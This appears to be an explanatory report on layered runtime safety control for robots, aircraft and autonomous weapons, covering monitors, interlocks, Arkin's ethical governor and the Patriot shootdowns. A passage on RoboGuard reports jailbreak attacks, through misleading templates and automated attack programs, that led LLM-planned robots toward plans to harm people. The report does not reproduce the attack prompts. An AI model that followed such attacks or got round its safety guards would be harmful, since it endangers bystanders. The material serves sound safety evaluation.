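
A proof that the patrol robot stops before the fence depends on a correct model, accurate sensors, a safe state the robot can still reach, and hardware that keeps the rule-based layer separate from the learned controller.

The model can be wrong about the robot or the world. If wet leaves halve the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop and overruns by 1 metre. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.8 metres in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop, so the monitor would have to start braking when the person was 3.4 metres away. Engineers can allow for such differences by planning for the worst case within stated bounds, such as the slipperiest permitted ground and the fastest likely walker, but the robot will then be slower and stop more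 often.

Even a perfect rule can fail if the sensor is wrong. Suppose the range sensor over-reads by 0.5 metres. When it reports the fence at 1.6 metres, the fence is really at 1.1. The monitor brakes as specified, but the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it overruns the fence by 0.5 metres. If the fence is solid, the robot hits it at about 1.4 metres per second. A barrier filter would fail in the same way, because it would stop the robot where it calculates the fence to be. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, they can subtract 0.5 from every reading. No fixed margin helps with a glass door, because the error could be 20 metres.

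The monitor can check for some faults, such as readings that stop changing or arrive late. The right response depends on the machine. The F-16's ground-collision system does not start its manoeuvre if a part it depends on has failed, because acting on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground, and because a pilot is there to take over. The patrol robot has no pilot, so it should stop if its scanner fails.

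Sometimes the robot cannot reach any safe state. When someone steps out 1 metre ahead of the robot while it is moving at full speed, the monitor can only cut the speed at impact to about 1.5 metres per second. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a less obvious version of this problem, in which the monitor raises a correct alarm after the robot has already left the region where its backup works. A test of the alarm alone would count this as a success, so testers also need to check that the robot recovers.

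A common-cause failure, such as a blinded camera, can defeat both layers at once. If both layers rely on the same camera image and the learned layer fails to detect a person in it, the monitor will probably fail too. Nesti and colleagues based their rover's monitor and backup on laser distances instead of camera images. But the rover's neural network used the same laser readings to steer, so a laser fault could still have disabled both layers.

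A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, separated the learned controller from the rule-based side. The learned controller could not reach the motors directly and could only place commands in a shared section of memory, where the rule-based side decided whether to use them. This protects the monitor if the learned side crashes or an attacker takes it over. However, both sides ran on the same chip, so a broken chip or a loss of power would have stopped both. A separate computer with its own power supply would give better protection but add weight.

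A proof can also describe a slightly different system from the one on the robot. The monitor for the pendulum should have predicted the next state before passing each command. Nesti and colleagues had it check only the current state, because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They saw no failures from this change, but the evidence for safety is now partly experimental and no longer a proof.

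### When stopping is not safe

A ground robot on a quiet site can stop almost anywhere, but a fixed-wing aircraft that stops will fall. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller should fly it in circles at a safe height. A small drone with rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts. If it needs six minutes to fly home and engineers want two minutes in reserve, the monitor has to send it home while at least eight minutes of battery remain. This rule has the same form as the stopping rule, with time in place of distance. A headwind would lengthen the flight home and make the eight-minute figure wrong, much as wet leaves make the patrol robot's stopping distance wrong.

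A vehicle under fire may be in more danger if it stops, so its backup controller might have to drive it behind a wall. To do that, the backup must locate the wall, check that the route is clear and work out where the shots are coming from, which takes much of the perception that makes the learned layer hard to trust. Heydari Shahna and Mattila solve part of the problem for their heavy robot. When the learned controller performs badly, a less precise but more robust controller keeps the robot moving, and the system shuts down only if the disturbance is too strong for that controller as well. This keeps the wheels under control but doesn't determine where the robot should go.

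Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that could help with the route. An unverified planner, even a learned one, can propose escape routes, as long as a separate checker accepts only those that are safe and lead to a safe place. If the planner fails to find a new route, the vehicle follows the last one the checker accepted. This is a weakness in combat, where a route that was safe two seconds ago may now have a person or another vehicle on it.

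An enemy can also exploit a stopping rule. Anyone who knows the patrol robot always stops for obstacles can trap it with two cardboard boxes. Removing the rule would endanger bystanders, so an army might use different rules for peacetime patrols and for combat. Someone then has to decide who may switch between the two sets of rules, and testers have to check the robot under both.

### What the rule-based layer costs

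The Department of Defense lists several drawbacks of runtime assurance. It makes the system more complex, it uses computing power that the robot may need for other work, and its monitors slow the software they check. The extra layer also needs verification and validation. The limits can be hard to define when they depend on many quantities.

Nesti and colleagues ran into several of these difficulties even on small machines. They had to divide the rover's sensors and ports between the two sides of the computer, which made design and debugging harder. The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. Sending its state to the network, running the calculation and getting the answer back took up to 3.98 milliseconds, so a larger network would not have finished in time.

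Limits become much harder to define as they depend on more quantities. The patrol robot's rule depends only on distance and speed. One general method for finding safe states divides each quantity into steps and checks every combination. With 100 steps each, two quantities give 10,000 combinations, while six give a trillion. Engineers can use approximations, but these may weaken the guarantee. Some dangers also come from combinations of events. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) deals with a robot arm working near batteries, where touching one terminal may be harmless but connecting both can cause a short circuit. A rule that treated every contact as dangerous would stop the robot from doing its job.

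### Needless interventions

A cautious monitor will sometimes stop the robot needlessly. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would cause about three needless stops per shift. Engineers could require two alarms in a row before the robot brakes, but this would add 0.2 metres to the stopping distance at full speed. It also wouldn't help if the same object, such as a drifting plastic bag, caused both alarms.

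Needless stops can be dangerous, as rear-end crashes into self-driving cars that braked hard suggest. They also tempt people to switch the protection off. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Because a system that pilots have switched off can't prevent collisions, the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

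The designers based their definition of a nuisance on pilots' behaviour. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. A similar study for the patrol robot could measure how close guards would let an obstacle come before braking.

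The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a needless stop could do. On a quiet site, it delays the patrol robot by a few seconds, so the monitor should be set to trigger easily. In combat, the same stop could get people killed. The Rover team kept the zones at the sides of their vehicle small because larger ones would have stopped it repeatedly in a corridor two metres wide. That was reasonable at the network's normal speed of up to 1 metre per second, but a faster vehicle would have needed more room.

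Interventions also help engineers judge the learned layer. If interventions double after the patrol robot's network is retrained, the network has probably got worse or the site has changed, even if the robot has not hit anyone. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide such a decline.

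## Can fixed rules govern the use of force?

The braking rule works because a machine can measure distance and speed. Some rules about force are just as easy to check. The armed patrol robot's interlock can confirm that the robot is inside the fence, its shift has not ended, a guard pressed the approval button in the last few seconds, and the gun is not pointing at the road. Each check compares a measurement or signal with a written limit, so nobody has to interpret it and an engineer can test it on both sides of the limit. A check fails if the clock, position sensor or button it relies on fails.

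The laws of war mostly depend on terms that no sensor measures. Soldiers may not attack civilians, or fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. They also may not attack a lawful target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Police rules depend on whether a suspect is a threat. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, points out that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense.

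A rule that replaced "combatant" with something visible, such as "carrying a weapon", would sometimes pick out the wrong targets, as Robert Sparrow explains in *Robots and respect* (2016). In many war zones, men who take no part in the fighting carry weapons as a matter of honour. A retired tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. An unconscious soldier may look to a computer much like one lying in ambush.

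### An exact rule with an uncertain input

The rule-based layer depends on a trained classifier even to determine whether a person is carrying a weapon. The classifier labels each person in the camera image "armed" or "unarmed", and the rule acts on that label. The label is correct only with some probability, even though the rule is exact.

Suppose one person in 1,000 is armed, and a robot's classifier is right 99% of the time for armed and unarmed people alike. Of 100,000 people who pass the robot, 100 are armed, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 unarmed people, which is 999. So 999 of the 1,098 people it flags, or 91%, are unarmed. A robot that relies on these flags could apply the rule "engage only if armed" correctly and still engage all 999. A test that checks only whether the robot applies its rule correctly would not detect these errors.

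The share of mistakes depends on who is present as well as on the classifier. These are the results for 100,000 people:

| Armed people | Classifier is right | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged | Unarmed share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |

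Testers therefore need to know the classifier's error rates and roughly how many armed people the robot will meet where it works. Checking several pictures of the same person helps only if the classifier makes different mistakes on each. A folded umbrella that looks like a rifle in one frame may look like a rifle in all of them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write the laws of war as rules that a robot could apply. In his final report to the US Army office that funded the work, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), he calls the result an artificial "conscience". Its central component, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

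The governor's constraints are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when troops may use force. Obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description that the operator can read, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. One prohibition, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

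When the robot proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor reports and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It blocks the attack if the robot is not certain enough of the target's identity, or if any prohibition applies.
3. It also blocks the attack unless at least one obligation calls for it, so the robot never fires merely because nothing forbids it.
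4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for a target of that importance.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, and the robot continues its mission. In layered control terms, the governor is a shield with unusually ambitious rules.

Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

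The simulation supplied the facts that are hardest to get in a real war, including a correctly identified enemy and a map of every protected building. The team openly assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately enough. A table of invented values set how much harm to civilians and property was acceptable. It allowed low harm at the second-lowest of five levels of military importance and high harm at the highest. People have to choose the entries in such a table and decide how important each target is, even if software can then look up the answer. *Ethical Robots*, an article about the project in Communications of the ACM, called it unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

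### The critics and Arkin's replies

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had built yet. By itself, it cannot tell a wounded soldier from a baby. Sharkey goes too far in writing that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype included a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter only draws conclusions from the facts it receives and cannot check whether they are true.

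Sharkey also distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon so that fewer civilians die, as the governor does when it searches for a release point. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In Sharkey's example, software might reduce the number of children killed by a strike near a school from 200 to 50, but someone still has to decide whether any military gain could justify killing 50 children.

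Part of Sharkey's case is out of date. In 2012 Sharkey thought a robot's sensors could reveal that something was human but not much else. Current models can describe a scene in detail, and an engineer could ask one whether a man in a picture is surrendering without first defining surrender. This avoids the need for the missing definition, but only by leaving the judgement to the learned layer.

One proposed remedy is for the robot to refer difficult cases to an operator. Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult case takes as much judgement as resolving it. This is a serious problem when a classifier is confident and wrong. The problem does not arise if the robot refers every shot to a person, because the robot then doesn't have to judge which cases are difficult.

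Arkin concedes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that the work is "baby-steps" towards a solution, and he lists identifying targets and recognising wounded fighters among the unsolved problems. But like Cummings, he would require robots only to do better than people, which he argues would save civilian lives. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.

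Suppose designers make the classifier in the earlier example so strict that it flags only half of the armed people but just one unarmed person in 10,000. Among the original 100,000 people, it would flag 50 armed people and about 10 unarmed ones, so the share of flagged people who are unarmed would fall from 91% to 17%. But it would miss the other 50 armed people. An army might accept that if only the robot were at risk, but not if soldiers were relying on the robot for protection.

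Sparrow rejects human performance as the standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. In Sparrow's view, a lower death toll justifies the robot only to someone who cares only about the number of deaths. In Arkin's own online survey, 66% of respondents also favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the figure does not represent the public. Applying either standard requires measured error rates, and the governor's simulation did not provide any.

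Arkin would limit such weapons to narrow missions. In Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he suggests clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, preferably in wars between states, where robots would meet fewer civilians. Clearing rooms is an odd choice, because families may be hiding in them. Sparrow agrees that the problem is easier in some settings, such as fights between submarines or aircraft, where few civilians could be mistaken for targets. Arkin supports a moratorium while researchers find out whether robots can protect civilians better than soldiers do, much as Cummings does for generative AI. Sparrow wants a ban, for reasons close to the campaigners' objection about human dignity.

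### Checking a language model's plan

Rules can also limit a robot that uses a language model to plan its movements from a request such as "inspect the loading bay". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks such plans before the robot carries them out.

The designer first writes safety rules in ordinary language, such as "do not harm anyone", and lists the commands the robot can perform. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects. A separate language model uses the rules and the map to work out, step by step, what each rule requires in those surroundings. It writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, if the map shows a person at the gate, the model might write "never go to the gate". This model does not receive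 the operator's request, because the wording of a request can sometimes bypass a language model's safety training.

The rest of the check uses no machine learning. A program translates the plan into the same formal language and uses the constraints to build a diagram of safe and unsafe states. It then follows the plan through the diagram one action at a time. If the plan ends in a safe state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that obeys the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed.

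A learned model wrote the constraints, and the proof doesn't show that they are the right ones. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the constraints match what the designer meant. In their tests, RoboGuard stopped most unsafe plans, and the failures happened when the rule-writing model omitted constraints or wrote unsuitable ones. In some cases the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. The map can also be wrong. If the robot's perception misses the person at the gate, nothing on the map will lead the model to forbid going there, and the formal check will approve the plan.

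The planner and the rule-writing model both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the same map. An object missing from the map, or a danger that GPT-4o tends to overlook, could therefore make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Using a different model for each job would reduce the risk from overlooked dangers but not from objects missing from the map.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several related systems. The Safety Chip checks each action as the planner proposes it. SELP has a model write several formal versions of an instruction and chooses among them by vote. Voting removes occasional errors, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. In a third system, a critic reviews completed runs and turns unsafe behaviour into new constraints, so the robot must act unsafely at least once before a constraint exists. That system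 also removes rules that trigger too often, which could include a correct but inconvenient rule.

All these systems depend on translating words into logic, and a formula can be grammatical but mean the wrong thing. A model might translate "do not fire unless the guard approves" as "if the guard approves, fire", which turns a permission into an order and no longer forbids firing without approval. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They warn that most of their survey's main findings rest on one or two studies in narrow fields. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) cites more encouraging research, in which models accurately turned descriptions of what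 a program should do into checkable conditions. Both could be right, because accuracy probably depends on how complicated and how precisely worded the rule is.

Engineers can translate rules that never change into formulas before deployment and have a person check each one. They cannot do this for constraints that a model writes while the robot explores, and RoboGuard is meant for surroundings that designers could not list in advance. Dantas and colleagues add that checks on running systems guarantee compliance only for single steps or short sequences. For example, a robot could carry ten boxes into a corridor without breaking a rule on any trip and still block the fire exit.

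### Limits on place and time

Fixed rules can at least limit the harm from a wrong judgement. A boundary and a time limit prevent a weapon from entering the next village or operating after its mission should have ended. Limits on where a robot operates can also make its classifier's identifications more reliable. If commanders send the robot where one person in ten is armed instead of one in 1,000, the share of people flagged as armed who are actually unarmed falls from 91% to 8% with no change to the software. Sparrow thinks a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce attacks on the wrong targets.

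However, setting a boundary does not establish who is inside it. A person can walk about 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a check that an area is empty soon goes out of date. Some civilians cannot leave after a warning because they are ill or have nowhere to go. Sparrow doubts that wounded or surrendering fighters are any easier to recognise inside a boundary than outside it.

The patrol robot can stay inside the fence and still fire a rifle bullet that travels more than a kilometre beyond it. The interlock therefore has to check the direction of fire as well as the robot's position.

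### Approved target lists

An approved list names the objects that a weapon may attack, such as a certain model of tank. If the list includes no people, the weapon should never target a person, although people in or near the tank may still die. Lists work best when few civilian objects resemble the listed ones.

The Harpy uses its list to rule targets out rather than to approve them. According to Sharkey, it compares each radar signal with a database and attacks if the radar is not a friendly one. An object missing from a list of approved targets is safe, but a friendly radar missing from the Harpy's database becomes a target. Sharkey adds that the weapon cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

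A list of target types cannot establish whether a particular object is a lawful target at that moment. A tank in a playground may match the list, and so may a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. If a learned classifier does the matching, it can also mistake a tractor for a tank.

### The firing interlock

An interlock that requires human approval returns the judgement to a person. In a simple design, a break in the firing circuit closes only when the guard's signal arrives. If that circuit is separate from the robot's main computer, an error in the learned layer cannot fire the weapon by itself. Each approval should apply to one tracked person and expire within seconds, or the robot could use it against somebody else who walks into view.

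The control that approves firing must also have no other function. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement, gives an example from the 2003 Iraq war. After a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a friendly Tornado aircraft, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready" status in preparation, not knowing or having forgotten that this would release the missiles. The order automatically started an attack on a second friendly aircraft.

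Even a well-designed interlock cannot ensure that the guard checks each alert carefully. In the original classifier example, a guard who rejects 95% of the mistaken alerts leaves about 50 unarmed people at risk, while one who approves everything by reflex leaves all 999. ARI shares Cummings's concern that time pressure encourages reflexive approval. A more accurate classifier may encourage it too. Guards soon learn to doubt alerts when 91% are false, but if 99% are correct, a guard may approve dozens in a row before a mistake comes up and will have little reason to look closely at it. The guard also needs information that the classifier did not have, such as a second camera angle, because the same blurred picture may fool them both.

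ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that must react faster. It says people need about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally and gain little from more than about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so these figures are only a rough guide for weapons. A delay gives the guard time to think, but the guard may not use it. A person can also run 25 metres in five seconds, and the robot's tracking software must follow the right person the whole way.

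### When the link fails

If approval arrives by radio, the safest rule is that the robot cannot fire without a working link, so that it never starts an attack nobody can call off. The guard's console could send a signal every second, and the interlock could lock the weapon whenever two in a row fail to arrive. The robot could then stop, return home or keep watching.

If a rule locks a robot's weapon whenever the radio link is lost, an enemy could disarm the robot by jamming the radio. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also says mistakes are especially dangerous then because nobody can intervene. Some weapons cannot keep a link. Sparrow notes that submarines have to stay silent in combat to avoid detection. A police robot can usually lock its weapon without serious risk, because officers nearby can take over or wait.

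A compromise is to let the robot attack only targets that a person selected before the link failed. U.S. Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would require this for uncrewed weapons. Jamming the link would not protect a target that an operator had already chosen, but the robot would be acting on an old decision. A targeted man may have dropped his gun, a bus may have stopped beside the tank, or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire that nobody can tell the robot about. Each approval therefore needs an expiry time, which could be hours for a fixed radar in empty country but only seconds for a person.

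## What is the evidence that layered control works?

Layered control has its best record in fighter aircraft, where the rule-based layer needs little data beyond the aircraft's position, its motion and the location of the ground. There is less evidence from ground robots, and it comes mostly from short demonstrations by the people who designed the layer. Few of these designers also ran the robot without the layer for comparison. The record also includes three well-documented failures, two of which involved only fixed rules and no machine learning.

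### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force finished testing the F-16's automatic ground-collision system in autumn 2010. Over 103 flights, the system pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. That is about 16 pull-ups per flight, so the test pilots must have triggered most of them on purpose. Tests like these are good evidence that the manoeuvre works in the dives that testers thought of.

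The service record covers unplanned dives. The system entered service in 2014, and by May 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, puts the total at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot has passed out in a hard turn.

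AFRL also says 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 would test this forecast. A count of saves isn't enough, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

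It also leaves out needless pull-ups. The designers worried a great deal about these, but it is much harder to find out how often they happen in everyday flying than to find the number of saves. The best available evidence is indirect. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft. Air forces would probably not keep buying a system that their pilots switched off.

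The Air Force developed and tested the system, and it also counts the saves. AFRL reported that a national commission on military aviation safety praised the system, but the commission relied on site visits and interviews and conducted no new flight tests.

The F-16's record is most relevant to the patrol robot's geofence, because both systems compare the machine's position and speed with a boundary on a stored map. It is a poor guide to how well the robot would protect bystanders, who move and are not on any map. The F-16 system also supervises a trained pilot, who almost never intends to hit the ground, whereas a learned controller might issue commands that would exceed its limits every few minutes, giving the rule-based layer another chance to fail each time.

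### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is closer to an autonomous robot because learned controllers have flown it. Its rule-based layer consists of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the learned controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every test was therefore no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

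In September 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, sometimes only 2,000 feet apart. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, according to an Air Force news report, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 earlier flights, in which DARPA's programme manager said pilots never had to take control either.

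This is hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's account, in which the test pilots kept switching the software off because of its novel manoeuvres. Both could be true if the pilots were being cautious and were never in real danger. A published log of every disconnection would settle the matter. It should include the automatic trips, since a trip can take control away from the software before the pilot acts. Gray had clearly experienced some trips, because he said that after one, "things still look like they're going bad initially". Without the number of trips, outsiders can't tell whether the learned controllers stayed within the limits by themselves or the trips kept them there.

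Unlike a robot patrolling alone at night, the X-62A also had a safety pilot on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a test flight of a neural-network controller, treats the safety trips as a second layer behind another rule-based one. Engineers would plan every scenario beforehand and test it in simulation, and the aircraft would keep enough distance for the pilot to recover if both layers failed.

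Most of the early flights were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and faced no jamming or uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight later X-62A flights in which software used an operational sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a live target. Lockheed developed the aircraft, so it has an interest in the result.

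Two other developments in 2026 could make the evidence more independent. ExecutiveGov reported that in April the school ran a campaign on enhanced safety rules, part of an effort to show that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding limits set by its users. The software came from a company outside the main contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A safety layer is more useful if it can restrain an unfamiliar controller, not just one built by its own designers. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a second converted F-16 at a different base, so testers could try to repeat the X-62A's results on another aircraft.

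### A pilot who tries to break the rules

The most detailed public results from the X-62A come from a test with a human at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter installed on the aircraft and based on control barrier functions, which blended the pilot's commands with a safe turn as the aircraft approached a limit. In September 2024, to simulate a bad controller, the pilot tried to cross a geofence, descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and pull hard enough on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g, or four times the normal force of gravity.

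Singletary and colleagues report that the filter passed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft inside the geofence and the altitude limits, but the measured force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

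An error of a fraction of a g does little harm to a pilot, but a similar error could matter for a robot that has to stop just short of a person. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the limit or using a better model of the aircraft. They worked with the Test Pilot School, but they tested their own design, and Singletary runs a company that develops such filters.

A neural network might expose weaknesses that a human pilot would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put this kind of filter over a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The researchers prevented violations by tuning the filter's settings. A stronger test would fix the settings first and then try situations not used for tuning.

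### Tests on ground robots

Nesti and colleagues tested their pendulum and rover in their own laboratory. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the monitor switched to the backup controller before it fell. For the rover, they replaced the network's commands with a constant command to drive at a wall at close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second. The safety zones slowed the rover and stopped it before it hit the wall. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

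The researchers also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast, but the zones slowed the rover down and it finished the 20-metre course.

The wall test is the most convincing of these, because it replaced the learned controller with one that would certainly have crashed. However, Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates and no matching runs with the monitor off. The zones had no effect in the ordinary run, since the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. Three of the seven authors work for Accelerat, the company whose software separated the two sides of the computer. The results support a simple braking layer for solid obstacles indoors. A police robot in a crowd would also have to handle people walking into its path from the side, where the zones were smaller.

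The heavy machine built by Heydari Shahna and Mattila shows that a switch between controllers can work on something that weighs 6,000 kilograms. They drove it along an S-shaped path at a crawl, with the left wheels moving at about 0.15 metres per second. After 82 seconds, they raised the motor commands 15% above what the learned controller had asked for. The error in wheel speed crossed its limit, the backup took over, and the machine finished the path with less precision. (The paper puts the switch at about 80 seconds, before the disturbance that caused it, so one of the two times must be wrong.)

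Heydari Shahna and Mattila ran the learned controller alone only in undisturbed conditions, so their experiments don't show whether it would have recovered without help. The disturbance was also too mild to trigger the second safety layer, which shuts the machine down, so only mathematical argument supports that layer so far. Heydari Shahna (2025) adds in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance* that a shutdown layer of this type stops the machine whenever performance crosses the limit, whether or not anyone is in danger.

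Ravichandran and colleagues compared robots with and without RoboGuard, the guard for robots that plan with a language model. They wrote 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit or finding the worst place to detonate a bomb. They tried each request in three simulated settings, making 210 attempts per method of attack.

| Method of attack | Unsafe plans without the guard | Unsafe plans with the guard |
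|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Request rewritten by an automated attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |

Against the attack program, the guard reduced the number of unsafe plans from about 194 to about 5. It blocked none of the harmless requests. Attackers who could see the guard's internal workings did somewhat better, but succeeded only 5.2% of the time.

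On a real wheeled robot, the attack program succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guard and in none with it. The effect is large, but the guard may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were the 2.3% from the simulation, it would have a 44% chance of stopping all 35 attempts.

The guard's effectiveness depends heavily on the language model that writes its constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the formal checking stayed the same. Some of the team had also helped design the attack program, so it would be useful for outsiders to test the guard with their own attacks.

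RoboGuard's results are relevant when a police robot's operator, or someone who has stolen the operator's password, asks for something forbidden. They provide little evidence about honest requests in confusing scenes. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that a robot able to do many jobs may need a guard with an equally broad understanding of safety. If so, engineers would lose much of the simplicity that makes a rule-based layer worth having.

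None of these trials covers an autonomous police robot, a legged robot, an armed ground vehicle or a layer that controls weapon release. The Fort Knox demonstration did not measure how often the person giving the order to fire would catch a mistake. The most useful public record on weapon release comes from an air-defence system that shot down the wrong aircraft.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software classified each radar track using fixed rules about speed, height and flight path, rather than rules learned from data. It could recommend an attack or, in some modes, start one.

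In the first case, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Bad input made the problem worse, because the Tornado's identification signal did not get through, probably owing to a fault on the aircraft. The last safeguard was the crew, who had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them.

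Ten days later, a Patriot battery again detected a missile that did not exist, and its interceptors killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The order to make the launchers "ready" had set off this attack, and the crew had unintentionally disabled the interlock.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and many flights passing several batteries, even a very small error rate was likely to result in a death. The board also found that crews had learned to trust the software, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

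The Patriot did engage the missiles it was meant to stop, and soldiers might have died without it. Its safeguards were much like those proposed for armed robots: fixed rules for identifying a target, an electronic check for friendly aircraft, and a human who could refuse to fire. But all of them depended on the same confused information about what was in the sky, so testing each one separately would not have revealed how they would fail together.

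### Boeing's MCAS

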